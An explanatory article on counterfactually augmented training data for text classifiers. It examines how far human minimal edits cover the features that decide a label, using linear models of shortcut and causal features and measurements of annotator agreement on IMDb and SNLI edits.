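# How much of what decides a label do human minimal edits cover? Edit diversity in counterfactually augmented text data

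## How label-flipping edits are collected and what they are meant to teach

Counterfactually augmented data is training data for text classifiers that pairs original texts with edited versions that have a different label. A text classifier learns from examples labelled by people to sort texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Researchers began asking people for such edits around 2019 because classifiers often get the right label from features that have little to do with a text's meaning. Each edit should be minimal, changing only what must change for the new label to be correct. A classifier trained on both versions should then learn which parts of a text decide its label.

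Whether this works depends on how much of the deciding evidence the editors change. Many texts offer several ways to flip the label, and an editor needs only one. If editors keep to a few obvious words, a classifier may learn those words and neglect other evidence that is just as good, and some misleading patterns may remain in the data. Most research on this problem dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns language models from the generation of BERT, which Google released in 2018, so its accuracy figures are out of date, though the question about the edits themselves is less so.

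### Shortcuts and causal features

The word "horror" appears more often in negative film reviews than in positive ones, but it names a genre, and plenty of people like horror films. A classifier trained in the ordinary way still learns to treat the word as a sign of a negative review, because it learns whatever predicts the label in its training examples. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word, on reviews from the film site IMDb. "Horror", "script" and "minutes" were among the words that counted most towards a negative label, and "romantic", "my" and "will" were among those that counted most towards a positive one.

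A property of this sort is a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. A causal feature bears on the correct label in every setting. Kaushik and colleagues take this distinction from the study of causation and ask what would happen if someone intervened on the property. Changing the horror film to a western leaves a hostile review hostile, but changing "dreadful" to "superb" may not. A fixed set of labelled reviews cannot show this difference, because "horror" and "dreadful" both merely correlate with the label, but a person can show it by editing the reviews.

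### Collecting the edits

Kaushik and colleagues hired their editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and admitted only US residents who had finished at least 500 jobs with an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 people who took part, 518 have work in the final data. The researchers set aside the longest fifth of the IMDb reviews to keep the editing manageable, selected 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive, and showed each review to two workers. They asked the workers to revise the review so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes.

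Over four weeks the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because they were spam or had not changed the sentiment. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the others they kept one revision at random, which gave 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. Keeping only one lost useful information, because two editors of the same review often changed different words and so showed different ways to flip the same label.

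The second task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues sampled 1,750 training pairs from SNLI, a collection of some 570,000 sentence pairs in which crowd workers had written hypotheses to fit descriptions of scenes. In one set of jobs, workers kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis once for each of the two labels that did not apply. In another set, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise in the same way, so each original could gain four revisions. Because the premise edits made the same hypothesis appear with all three labels, a classifier could no longer predict the label well from the hypothesis alone.

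Three other workers then judged every revised pair. The researchers accepted unanimous judgments and otherwise judged the pair themselves. They kept an original only if it had valid revisions of both sentences for both new labels. This removed about 9% of the data and left 6,664 revised training pairs, or roughly 8,300 with the originals.

These checks were imperfect. In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) had three new annotators label each pair in a sample of the human NLI revisions. The majority chose the intended label for 82.6% of the pairs, and the label differed from the original's in 88.2%. Some of the roughly one in six revisions that missed their intended label must reflect honest disagreement, since the border between neutral and contradiction is hard to draw.

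Workers earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole collection cost $10,778.14. In the pilot studies, revising a film review took about five minutes, or $7.80 an hour. A flat fee per accepted revision gives the highest hourly pay to workers who make the fastest edits that will pass. The instruction against unnecessary changes also encourages quick edits, and no instruction called for variety.

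Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) used a different design in *More Bang for Your Buck*. They took yes/no questions about paragraphs of text from the BoolQ dataset and told workers to flip the answer by adding or removing up to four terms in the question. Workers wrote several versions of each question, continuing until a trained model had low confidence in its answer to one of them. This expanded about 4,000 questions to 17,000. An edited question cost $0.20, while the researchers estimated that a new one would cost about $0.60, and at those prices the edits were good value. When they assumed equal prices, and so compared training sets of equal size, the edits brought no clear gain.

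### Why pairing should cancel a shortcut

The case for these collections is that words with no bearing on the label stop predicting it once the edited reviews are added. Suppose that *n* of the original reviews contain the word "horror" and that *k* of those are negative. Editors flip the label of every one but leave "horror" in place, since the genre doesn't affect the verdict. The revisions then include *n* reviews with "horror", of which *n* − *k* are negative. In the combined data, 2*n* reviews contain the word and *k* + (*n* − *k*) = *n* of them are negative, which is exactly half for any *k*. For example, if 70 of 100 horror reviews were negative to begin with, 30 of their revisions are, making 100 negative reviews out of 200. In the experiment of Kaushik and colleagues, the linear classifier did stop relying on such words when trained on both versions.

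Breaking the association between a word and a label takes both the original and the revised reviews. In the revisions alone the association is reversed, with "horror" now linked to a positive label, so a classifier trained only on revisions does poorly on originals. A support vector machine, one of the linear classifiers in the study, scored 80.0% on original reviews and 51.0% on revised ones after training on originals. After training on revisions, it scored 91.2% on revised reviews and 58.3% on originals. After training on both, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on revisions. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) report a consistent result in *Competency Problems*. They tested how far each word's association with a label departed from chance in IMDb reviews edited by experts. In the edited reviews alone, these associations appeared to depart from chance at least as much as in the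 originals.

The counting argument is incomplete because it covers only one word at a time. A model that can tell originals from revisions could still treat "horror" as evidence for one label in the originals and for the other label in the revisions. To test whether a model can tell them apart, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to do so, and it was right on 77.3% of film reviews, against 50% for guessing. So the cancellation is reliable for a model that only adds up word weights, but less so for a more flexible one.

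More troubling for the method, the same argument applies to words that are not shortcuts. Suppose a complaint about the acting really does count against the film, but editors regularly leave it in because they can make the review positive by other means. The complaint will then occur equally often under both labels in the combined data, just as a mention of the film's genre does. Joshi and He (2021) worked out this consequence for linear models in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

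### Early results

Even so, the first tests were encouraging. Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on 3,400 film reviews, half original and half revised, and compared them with the same models trained on 3,400 unedited reviews. This size-matched baseline matters because more training text usually helps, whatever it contains. They measured out-of-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on data from a source other than the training data, using Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

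| Model | Amazon, augmented | Amazon, size-matched | Twitter, augmented | Twitter, size-matched | Yelp, augmented | Yelp, size-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 77.1 | 74.7 | 66.5 | 61.2 | 87.6 | 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6 | 66.9 | 73.9 | 64.6 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| ELMo | 78.4 | 79.1 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 87.2 | 82.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 82.7 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 55.3 | 86.2 | 78.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 79.3 | 89.4 | 85.3 |

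Models trained on the augmented data did better in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons. The exception was ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, which scored 78.4% on Amazon reviews with the edits and 79.1% without. On the original film reviews, BERT did slightly worse with augmented data (88.5%) than with the size-matched set (90.2%). *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gives the natural explanation for the gains elsewhere, which is that film genre is irrelevant to reviews of kitchen appliances, whereas "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same in any review.

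Some of the larger margins in the table overstate the benefit of augmented training. The 2019 test sets did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts. When the 2020 paper repeated the comparison on sets that did, augmented training still came out ahead in all twelve comparisons (ELMo was not among the models), but the margin for Naive Bayes on Amazon reviews fell from 15.7 points to 4.3. BERT's margin fell from 5.1 points to 3.3 on Amazon and grew from 3.6 to 10.2 on Twitter. Augmented training therefore does help with sentiment, but how much it helps depends a good deal on the model and the test set.

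For NLI, the benefit mostly did not appear. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, did no better on sentence pairs from other sources after training on the 8,300 augmented pairs than after training on 8,300 unedited ones. Joshi and He found that RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% without them, while BERT scored 60.2% with them and 59.7% without. This lack of benefit needs explaining, and it is not limited to those older models. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that edits generated by large language models made NLI classifiers less robust in English, though more robust in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

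### A sufficient change is not a full list of causes

An example from Joshi and He shows a possible problem with minimal edits. The premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis that the two children near the lady are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" is enough on its own to make the pair a contradiction. Each edit is minimal and correct, but an editor who has made one has finished the task and has no reason to make the other.

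So a minimal edit shows one change that is enough to flip the label, but not everything that affects the label. In the pair with "drinking", the word "two" appears in both versions, one labeled entailment and the other contradiction, just as "horror" appeared in both versions of the film review. Joshi and He note that a Naive Bayes classifier trained on just this pair would give no weight to any word except the verbs. A model trained on unedited pairs might learn to check the numbers.

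Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, supply definitions that make the point exact. Let *Y* be the label and *X* a feature of the text, and write *Y*(*X* = *x*) for the label the text would have if someone set the feature to *x* and kept everything else. For a feature value *x* and a label *y* in a given context, there are two probabilities:

- necessity: P( *Y*(*X* ≠ *x*) ≠ *y* | *X* = *x*, *Y* = *y* ), the chance that the label changes when something else replaces the feature;
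- sufficiency: P( *Y*(*X* = *x*) = *y* | *X* ≠ *x*, *Y* ≠ *y* ), the chance that putting the feature in produces the label.

The edit from "eating" to "drinking" is evidence that "eating" is necessary for entailment in that sentence, although other replacements, such as "devouring", would have kept the label. The edit doesn't show that "two" is also necessary, but a different edit would have. The definitions also separate two kinds of words that people call shortcuts. A genre word is neither necessary nor sufficient, while "not" in a hypothesis is often necessary, since removing it changes the label. But "not" is far from sufficient, so a classifier that predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains it is using real evidence as a shortcut.

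How many causal features an edit covers depends on the task. A premise entails a hypothesis only if every claim in the hypothesis follows, so an editor can undo the entailment by breaking a single claim. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give a similar case from a task in which a caption is true or false of a pair of photographs. The caption mentions two similarly coloured chow dogs, and it becomes false if the dogs are changed to cats, if two becomes three, or if the dogs are differently coloured. They concede that any set of such edits "will necessarily be incomplete". Turning a contradiction into an entailment takes more work, because the editor has to repair every claim that conflicts with the premise, but the claims that were already true still go untouched.

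The label of a long film review, by contrast, sums up many opinions, so one kind adjective in a negative review does not make it positive. Gardner and colleagues print part of a review that says the director's efforts amount to very little, the premise is merely promising and the film fails to connect with its audience. To make the review positive, the editor changed it to say that the efforts come to fruition, the premise is perfect, the gags are hilarious and the film connects deeply with its audience. The editor kept the opening praise of the director's ambition because it already suited the new label.

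*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of these edits. The reviews in the data of Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton average about 184 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the distance between original and revision is 0.14 of the length. The SNLI texts average 7.5 tokens, with a distance of 0.42. If we read the distance as a share of tokens, a revised review differs from its original by about 26 tokens and a revised NLI sentence by about three. The NLI edit rewrites a larger share of its text but can change only one or two ideas.

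Partial coverage means that edits change some causal features and leave others unchanged. This may explain why the edits helped with sentiment but did little for NLI, though the two collections also differ in the number of labels, the number of revisions per original and the tests that followed, and these differences could also explain the results. The natural remedy for partial coverage would be greater edit diversity, meaning a set of edits that together make more kinds of change or alter more causal features. Researchers usually track diversity by edit type, which groups edits by form, such as inserting words, negating or changing a number. Edit type is an imperfect stand-in for a causal feature because edits of the same type can change different facts, as when "eating" becomes "drinking" and "dogs" becomes "cats" through simple word swaps.

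### Two separate harms

Joshi and He distinguish two ways that narrow edits could harm a model. The model may neglect causal features that the editors left unchanged, such as the number of children in the pizza example. It may also keep using existing shortcuts or learn new ones that the edits introduce. If editors routinely produced contradictions by inserting "not", that word would be more strongly correlated with the contradiction label in the augmented data than in the original data.

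Edits can stop a model from relying on irrelevant words without teaching it the full range of features that decide a label, and the reverse is also possible. Edits that changed only verbs might end all reliance on irrelevant words but leave the model unable to count. Even if the edits covered verbs, numbers, places and much else, "not" might still appear far too often in the contradictions.

They also require different evidence. Neglect shows up when a model trained on unedited text does better than one trained on the edits in cases where the deciding word is of a kind the editors did not change. Reliance on a shortcut shows up when the shortcut and the correct label disagree, for example when a tester appends a harmless phrase containing "not" to a sentence and the model changes its answer. Out-of-domain accuracy, the measure behind both the early hopes and the later disappointment, is affected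 by both problems and also by how varied the training text is. The 8,300 augmented NLI pairs were made from only about 1,700 originals, while the 8,300 pairs in the size-matched baseline were written separately. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 distinct four-word sequences in the augmented set and 60,200 in the baseline, so a model trained on the edits could do worse just because its training text was less varied.

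## What simple mathematical models predict when only some causal features are edited

Unlike out-of-domain accuracy, a mathematical model can separate neglect from reliance on shortcuts. The models in this literature treat a text as a list of numbers, one for each feature, and a classifier as a weighted sum of those numbers. This leaves out nearly everything about language, but researchers can calculate exactly which features a classifier will rely on after training on edited texts.

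### Why a classifier uses a shortcut at all

If the praise or blame in a review settles its label, a classifier has no obvious need for the genre. In their 2020 paper, Kaushik and colleagues used a small model to show why it may use the genre anyway:

- *x*₁ = *z* + noise
- *x*₂ = *z* + noise
- *y* = *x*₁ + noise

Here *x*₁ is the causal feature, *x*₂ is the shortcut and *y* is the label, which this model treats as a number. The background factor *z* affects both features. In film reviews, *z* might be the typical production quality of a genre. The full model has an adjustable coefficient on each link, but setting every coefficient and noise variance to 1 keeps the arithmetic short.

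Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a weighted sum by minimising squared errors, gives *x*₁ a weight of 1 and *x*₂ a weight of 0. The shortcut correlates with the label, but it adds nothing to what *x*₁ already provides. This changes if the training data contain only a noisy measurement of *x*₁. With measurement noise of variance *v*, the weights become:

- on the causal feature, 3 / (3 + 2*v*)
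- on the shortcut, *v* / (3 + 2*v*)

At *v* = 1, the causal feature has a weight of 0.6 and the shortcut has a weight of 0.2. As *v* approaches infinity, these weights approach 0 and 0.5. The shortcut gains weight because it carries information about *z*, and therefore about the part of *x*₁ that the noise hides. Noise in the shortcut lowers its weight and raises that of the causal feature. If the measurements of both features have noise of variance 1, the weights are 0.625 for the causal feature and 0.125 for the shortcut.

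Kaushik and colleagues admit that the words of a review aren't measured with noise. But they argue that a neural network trained on a limited number of reviews forms only a rough internal representation of the causal feature, and that this has much the same effect as measurement noise would.

Suppose someone sets *x*₁ by hand, regardless of *z*. The shortcut then has no connection with *x*₁ or *y*, and its weight is zero however noisy the measurement. Kaushik and colleagues see editing as an intervention of this kind. The resemblance is imperfect because editors make sure each review has one value of *x*₁ for each label, rather than picking values at random.

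The same paper offers a second reading, in which the reviewer's opinion (the label) produces the words. Because the words are an imperfect sign of the opinion, the shortcut gets some weight even without measurement noise. An editor writes the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else unchanged, which also breaks the link between the label and the shortcut.

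Both versions of the model contain a single causal feature, so an edit changes either all of the causal evidence or none of it. Neither version can represent a partial edit, such as changing "eating" to "drinking" but leaving "two" alone.

### Splitting the causal evidence in two

Joshi and He made room for that editor. In their model the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it produces three groups of features:

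- E = *y*·*e* + noise, the causal features that editors change
- U = *y*·*u* + noise, the causal features that editors leave alone
- S = *y*·*s* + noise, the shortcuts

The symbols *e*, *u* and *s* stand for fixed lists of numbers, and every noise term is independent with variance 1. A positive text therefore has features scattered around *e*, *u* and *s*, and a negative text has features scattered around −*e*, −*u* and −*s*. The squared length of a list, written |*e*|² for *e*, measures how much evidence about the label that group of features holds. U and S look alike in the training data and differ only in other settings, where U keeps the same link to the label but S may not.

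Take ordinary training first. Let *m* be the three lists joined together. Two different features vary together only because both follow the label, so their covariance is the product of their entries in *m*. The covariance of a feature with the label is just its entry in *m*. The least-squares weights *w* then solve

(*I* + *mm*ᵀ) *w* = *m*, which gives *w* = *m* / (1 + |*m*|²),

where *I* is the identity matrix and *mm*ᵀ is the table of all the products. Joshi and He set the total causal evidence, |*e*|² + |*u*|², to 1 and the shortcut evidence, |*s*|², also to 1. So |*m*|² is 2, and every weight is a third of the corresponding mean. An ideal classifier would ignore the shortcuts. Solving the same equation for the causal features alone gives it the weights *e*/2 and *u*/2.

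Next, suppose editors change all the causal features. Joshi and He find that the shift that makes the new label most likely moves a text to the average position of the opposite class. A positive text moves by −2*e* and −2*u*, and its shortcuts stay the same. Every shortcut value now occurs once with each label, so the covariance between S and the label is zero. The covariance between S and the causal features is also zero, because it is positive in the originals and equally negative in the revisions. S therefore gets no weight, and the causal features get weights of *e*/2 and *u*/2. This is the ideal classifier, even though the training data don't identify which features are shortcuts.

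Finally, suppose editors change E but not U. U then stays the same when the label flips, as S does, so the same cancellation gives it a weight of zero. The remaining weights are *e*/(1 + *a*), where *a* = |*e*|² is the share of the causal evidence that the edits cover.

| Training data | Weights on E | Weights on U | Weights on S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | *e*/3 | *u*/3 | *s*/3 |
| Originals and complete edits | *e*/2 | *u*/2 | 0 |
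| Originals and edits to E only | *e*/(1 + *a*) | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the worry about narrow edits mathematically. A classifier trained on unedited text makes some use of U, but it makes none after training on the edits.

### The break-even point

Whether narrow edits do more harm than good depends on how much evidence U holds compared with S. Joshi and He's Proposition 1 puts a number on this. They test on texts whose causal features behave as before but whose shortcuts are pure noise, and define a classifier's error as the average squared gap between its output and the ideal classifier's output. If the classifier's weights on the causal features miss the ideal ones by *d*, and its weights on the shortcuts are *t*, the error is

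|*d*|² + (*d*·*c*)² + |*t*|²,

where *c* is *e* and *u* joined together, and *d*·*c* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The outer terms come from the noise in the features, and the middle term comes from the dependence of the causal features on the label.

For a classifier trained on originals only, *d* is *c*/2 − *c*/3 = *c*/6 and *t* is *s*/3. The error is 1/36 + 1/36 + 1/9 = 1/6, or about 0.167. For a classifier trained with edits to E only, *t* is zero, but *d* has two parts: *e*/2 − *e*/(1 + *a*) for the edited features and *u*/2 for the neglected ones. Substituting these and simplifying gives

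error with incomplete edits = (1 − *a*) / (2(1 + *a*)).

If the edits reach a quarter of the causal evidence, the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error without edits. If they reach nine tenths, the error is 0.026. The error is the same with and without edits at *a* = 0.5.

Proposition 1 gives a different threshold, with incomplete edits doing worse than no edits whenever *a* is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. The discrepancy comes from the covariance between the edited and unedited causal features, which is needed to expand the squared gap in the paper's appendix. This covariance is not zero, because both groups of features follow the label, and Joshi and He include it in the covariance matrix earlier in the same proof. In the last step they set it to zero, which gives an error of 1/2 + *a*/(1 + *a*) − *a*. This is too high for every *a* between 0 and 1.

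| Share of causal evidence edited (*a*) | Error with the missing term restored | Error by the published formula | Test texts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69% |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76% |
| 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 78% |
| 0.90 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 83% |
| No edited texts | 0.167 | 0.167 | 76% |

The last column gives accuracy under the same assumptions. The ideal classifier gets 84% right, since the noise makes some texts impossible to classify. Accuracy with edits also equals accuracy without them at *a* = 0.5. The proposition's main claim, that edits to a small part of the evidence can be worse than no edits, still holds after the correction, but the range in which edits hurt is smaller. Edits that reach 60% of the causal evidence help, although the published threshold implies that they hurt.

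Narrow edits are more likely to help when a dataset is badly contaminated by shortcuts than when it is fairly clean. The break-even point above assumes that the shortcut evidence, |*s*|², is 1. If it is *r* instead, the break-even point is *a* = 1/(1 + *r*). When the shortcuts hold four times as much evidence as all the causal features together, edits help once they cover more than 20% of the causal evidence. When the shortcuts hold a quarter as much, the edits have to cover more than 80%.

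### Myopia

Fan, Chen and colleagues named the neglect of unedited causal features "myopia" in *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023), but did not derive it there. A longer paper from the same group, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), derives it from Fisher's linear discriminant, which finds the weighted sum of features that puts the averages of two classes far apart relative to the spread within each class. For independent features, each weight is proportional to the feature's class average divided by its variance.

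With the same three groups of features, training on originals gives weight to all three, training on narrow edits gives weight only to the edited group, and the ideal classifier gives weight to both causal groups. Fan and colleagues compare the classifiers by the angle between their lists of weights. The cosine of the angle is 1 when a classifier weighs the features in the same proportions as the ideal one, and it falls as they diverge:

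- trained on originals: 1 / √(1 + shortcut / (edited + unedited))
- trained with edits: 1 / √(1 + unedited / edited)

Each word in these formulas stands for the sum of the squared weights of that group in the classifier trained on originals.

Suppose the squared weights are 4 for the edited features, 1 for the unedited ones and 1 for the shortcuts. The cosine is then 0.913 for the original data and 0.894 for the augmented data, so the edits make the result slightly worse even though they cover most of the causal evidence. If the squared weight of the shortcuts rises to 4, the cosine for the original data falls to 0.745. The cosine for the augmented data stays at 0.894, which is now much higher, because the classifier trained on those data does not use the shortcuts.

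The two formulas also provide a check on Proposition 1. Under Joshi and He's assumptions, the squared weights of the edited and unedited features add up to 1, and the squared weight of the shortcuts is also 1. The two cosines are then equal when the edited features hold exactly half of the causal evidence. This matches the corrected threshold rather than 0.767, even though Fan and colleagues' formulas measure something else.

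Fan and colleagues use the formulas to explain why the edits helped with sentiment more than with NLI. They argue that sentiment is a simple task with few causal features, so editors change most of them, whereas NLI has many. They offer this as an intuition and did not count the features in either task. The formula depends on the ratio of unedited to edited evidence, not on the number of features by itself. An editor has to reverse most of the opinions in a review to flip its label but only one claim to undo an entailment, so their conclusion may be right even if sentiment has no fewer causal features than NLI.

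The two classifiers can be blended by adding λ times the weights learned from originals to 1 − λ times the weights learned with edits. The best λ is unedited / (unedited + shortcut), in squared weights as before, and it brings the blend closer to the ideal than either classifier alone. In the first example above, λ = 0.5 raises the cosine to 0.949. With the stronger shortcut, λ = 0.2 raises it to 0.917. The original texts still contain the evidence that narrow edits conceal, and Fan and colleagues designed a training method to recover it. But the best λ depends on how much of the remaining evidence is causal and how much is shortcut, and a learner cannot tell this from the training data.

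### When a shortcut survives

In Joshi and He's equations, partial coverage on its own causes neglect of the unedited causal features, but not reliance on shortcuts, the other harm they describe. The shortcut gets zero weight whether editors change all the causal features or only some, provided that each original has one revision and the editor does not change the shortcut.

A shortcut survives if there are too few revisions. Let *p* be the share of revised texts in a training set with two equally common labels. The originals contribute the shortcut's old correlation in proportion to 1 − *p*, and the revisions contribute its reverse in proportion to *p*. The combined set therefore keeps (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, of the old correlation. In a 2019 experiment, Kaushik and colleagues added about 1,700 revised film reviews to 19,000 originals. There *p* is about 8%, so any word the editors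 did not touch keeps about 84% of its correlation with the label. If 70% of the original reviews containing "horror" were negative, about 67% of those in the combined set are. In Joshi and He's regression with complete edits, the shortcut would keep about 76% of its former weight.

The causal features that editors neglected also keep 84% of their correlation when the edits are diluted in this way. Adding more original text to a set of narrow edits therefore recovers the lost evidence and the shortcuts in the same proportion.

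With three labels, if the revisions are spread evenly over the two labels that the original did not have, an untouched feature keeps 1 − 3*p*/2 of its old association, which reaches zero at two revisions per original. The NLI collection has four, so *p* is 0.8 and the result is −0.2, a slight overcorrection. If 60% of the originals containing a word were labeled contradiction and none of the four revisions changed that word, 28% of the examples containing it in the combined set would be labeled contradiction, slightly below the one third expected by chance.

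Editors can also cancel a shortcut by flipping the label in only some of their edits. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues treat a text as a list of features, each present or absent. They prove that edited texts, taken without their originals, show no association between single features and labels only if the source texts had none, every edit changes every feature, or half of the edits change the label. Only the last is a practical way to repair a biased dataset. The calculation above can include this case. With two labels, if an edit flips the label with probability *f*, an untouched feature keeps 1 − 2*pf* of its correlation. This is zero for paired data when *p* = 1/2 and *f* = 1, and for edited texts alone when *p* = 1 and *f* = 1/2.

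Gardner and colleagues found a pattern of this kind in two sets of expert edits. For the median word in the edited BoolQ questions, the label had changed in 43% of cases, and most words no longer had a detectable association with the answer. Every edited film review had a new label, which fits the associations that persisted in that set. Their proof assumes that which features are edited is unrelated to whether the label flips. They call this assumption unrealistic for human editors and treat the result as a guideline, so the agreement with the two datasets supports the rule but does not establish it.

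The results so far assume that editors leave the shortcut alone. If they change it along with the label, adding more pairs does not remove it. Suppose again that 70 of 100 horror reviews are negative, and that editors who turn the negative ones positive delete the word "horror" from 20 of them. The combined set then has 100 negative reviews with the word and 80 positive ones, so 56% are negative. If the editors had always kept the word, the split would be even. In Joshi and He's notation, an edit that shifts the shortcuts by *z*ₛ when a text goes from positive to negative leaves them with a covariance of −*z*ₛ/2 with the label. This holds even if the shortcuts had no connection with the label beforehand, so edits can create a shortcut as well as preserve one. Fan and colleagues likewise show, using Fisher's discriminant, that a shortcut gets some weight whenever its average still differs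 between the classes.

Routinely inserting "not" to make contradictions is a shift of this kind, and others are harder to avoid. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the problem in training reward models, which score a language model's answers. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one chosen respect, but some irrelevant properties also change. The paper describes separating these from the intended change as very hard. Its remedy leaves the answers' text unchanged and pairs them with an unrelated question, which is meant to train the reward model to ignore these irrelevant properties.

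### What the models assume

The result that neglected evidence gets zero weight depends on how editors respond to that evidence. In Joshi and He's model they do not respond to it, because the features are independent given the label and every edit shifts E by the same amount. Real editors have to compensate for it, because making a negative review positive takes less new praise if the review already contains a strong compliment that the editor means to keep.

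Suppose a text has one edited feature E and one unedited feature U, which are independent in the originals, and its label is positive whenever E + U is above zero. An editor reverses the sign of the total by changing only E, so the new value of E is −E − 2U. Each value of U now occurs once with each label, so U has zero correlation with the label. Yet least squares gives E and U equal weights, because adding them still classifies every original and revision correctly. The size of the edit reflects how much unedited evidence the editor had to overcome. Zero correlation therefore leads to zero weight only if the edits don't depend on the rest of the text. The neglect of unedited features should thus be less severe for sentiment, where evidence adds up, than for a hypothesis that becomes false as soon as one claim in it fails. Fan and colleagues list the lack of interactions between causal features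 as a limitation of their analysis.

Gardner and colleagues object more fundamentally to the split between causal features and shortcuts. They hold that no single word should carry information about the label in a task that requires understanding. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and judges the whole. On this view, "two" should have no correlation with entailment in a dataset, since the word matters only in comparison with the number in the premise. The harm would come from a model failing to make that comparison, which a model with one weight per word cannot represent.

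Because these models are linear, they may overstate both the benefit of the edits against shortcuts and the harm the edits do. A network that can tell originals from revisions, as BERT could for 77.3% of film reviews, might reverse its reading of "horror" whenever it classifies a review as a revision. If its errors are random, combining the word with that classification keeps 2 × 0.773 − 1, or about 55%, of the correlation that pairing was supposed to remove. New reviews are all unedited, so the network would mostly treat them as originals and use the genre much as before. It could use the causal features that the edits left unchanged in the same way. A linear model cannot learn such a rule, though a network won't necessarily learn it either.

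The equations also describe a learner with no prior training. BERT and its successors learn a good deal about numbers, places and negation from other text before training on edits, and a few thousand narrow examples do not necessarily erase that knowledge.

The hardest problem is connecting the symbols to actual text. Joshi and He note that causal features in language tasks usually correspond to meaning, which makes them difficult to define, and their experiments instead use spans of words grouped by edit type. Kaushik and colleagues call their own analysis speculative and concede a gap between messy text and a neat list of independent numbers. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with the task of turning American English into British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become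 "parliament" depends on whether the country is thought to determine only a text's spelling or also its subject. Feder and colleagues argue that if annotators settle such questions by intuition, it is hard to say what the resulting data guarantee.

All these predictions depend on *a*, which is subject to the same uncertainty. Calculating *a* for the IMDb or SNLI edits would require a complete list of the causal features in each text and a measure of how much evidence each one provides. No such list exists, so the equations cannot show whether a real collection falls above or below the break-even point.

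## What annotators actually changed

Researchers have compared originals with their revisions to measure how often two editors changed the same places, sort edits by grammatical form, and search the changed words for particular kinds of terms. The results give a fair idea of which edits people favour. They are less informative about coverage, because a record of changes omits the evidence that an editor could have changed but didn't.

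### Two editors of the same review

Kaushik and colleagues gave every film review to two workers so they could measure how much the workers' edits agreed. The researchers marked each position in the original where a worker had replaced or inserted text. They then calculated the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of marks, which is the number of positions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Overall, it was 25.5%.

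| Length of review (tokens) | Replacements | Insertions | Both together | Share of one worker's places that the other also edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 35.6% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 59% |
| 51–100 | 25.7% | 20.8% | 32.7% | 49% |
| 101–150 | 20.0% | 14.4% | 26.3% | 42% |
| 151–200 | 17.2% | 12.2% | 23.4% | 38% |
| 201–250 | 15.0% | 11.0% | 21.6% | 36% |
| 251–300 | 14.8% | 11.5% | 20.3% | 34% |
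| 301–329 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 16.2% | 28% |
| All reviews | 19.3% | 14.3% | 25.5% | 41% |

The last column converts the combined similarity *J* into 2*J*/(1 + *J*), which is correct if the two workers edited equally many places.

The workers agreed far more than they would have by chance. A revision typically differs from its original by about 14% of the review's length, and two people who each picked 14% of the positions at random would have a similarity of about 7.5%. Even so, if both workers had changed everything that affected the label and nothing else, they would have edited mostly the same positions. Some of the disagreement is superficial, since one worker can reverse an opinion by inserting "hardly" and the other by replacing the adjective that follows. The combined similarity is higher than the similarity for replacements or insertions alone, which suggests that workers often edited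 the same position in different ways. The remaining disagreement means that at least one worker missed something relevant or changed something unnecessarily.

These figures can give a rough estimate of coverage, using a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. That share also estimates how much of the whole population was in the first catch. Similarly, if two editors choose independently from the same pool of places worth editing, the last column of the table estimates how much of the pool each editor covers. The estimate is 41% on average, 59% in the shortest reviews and 28% in the longest. At the average rate, two editors together would cover about 65% of the pool, and five about 93%.

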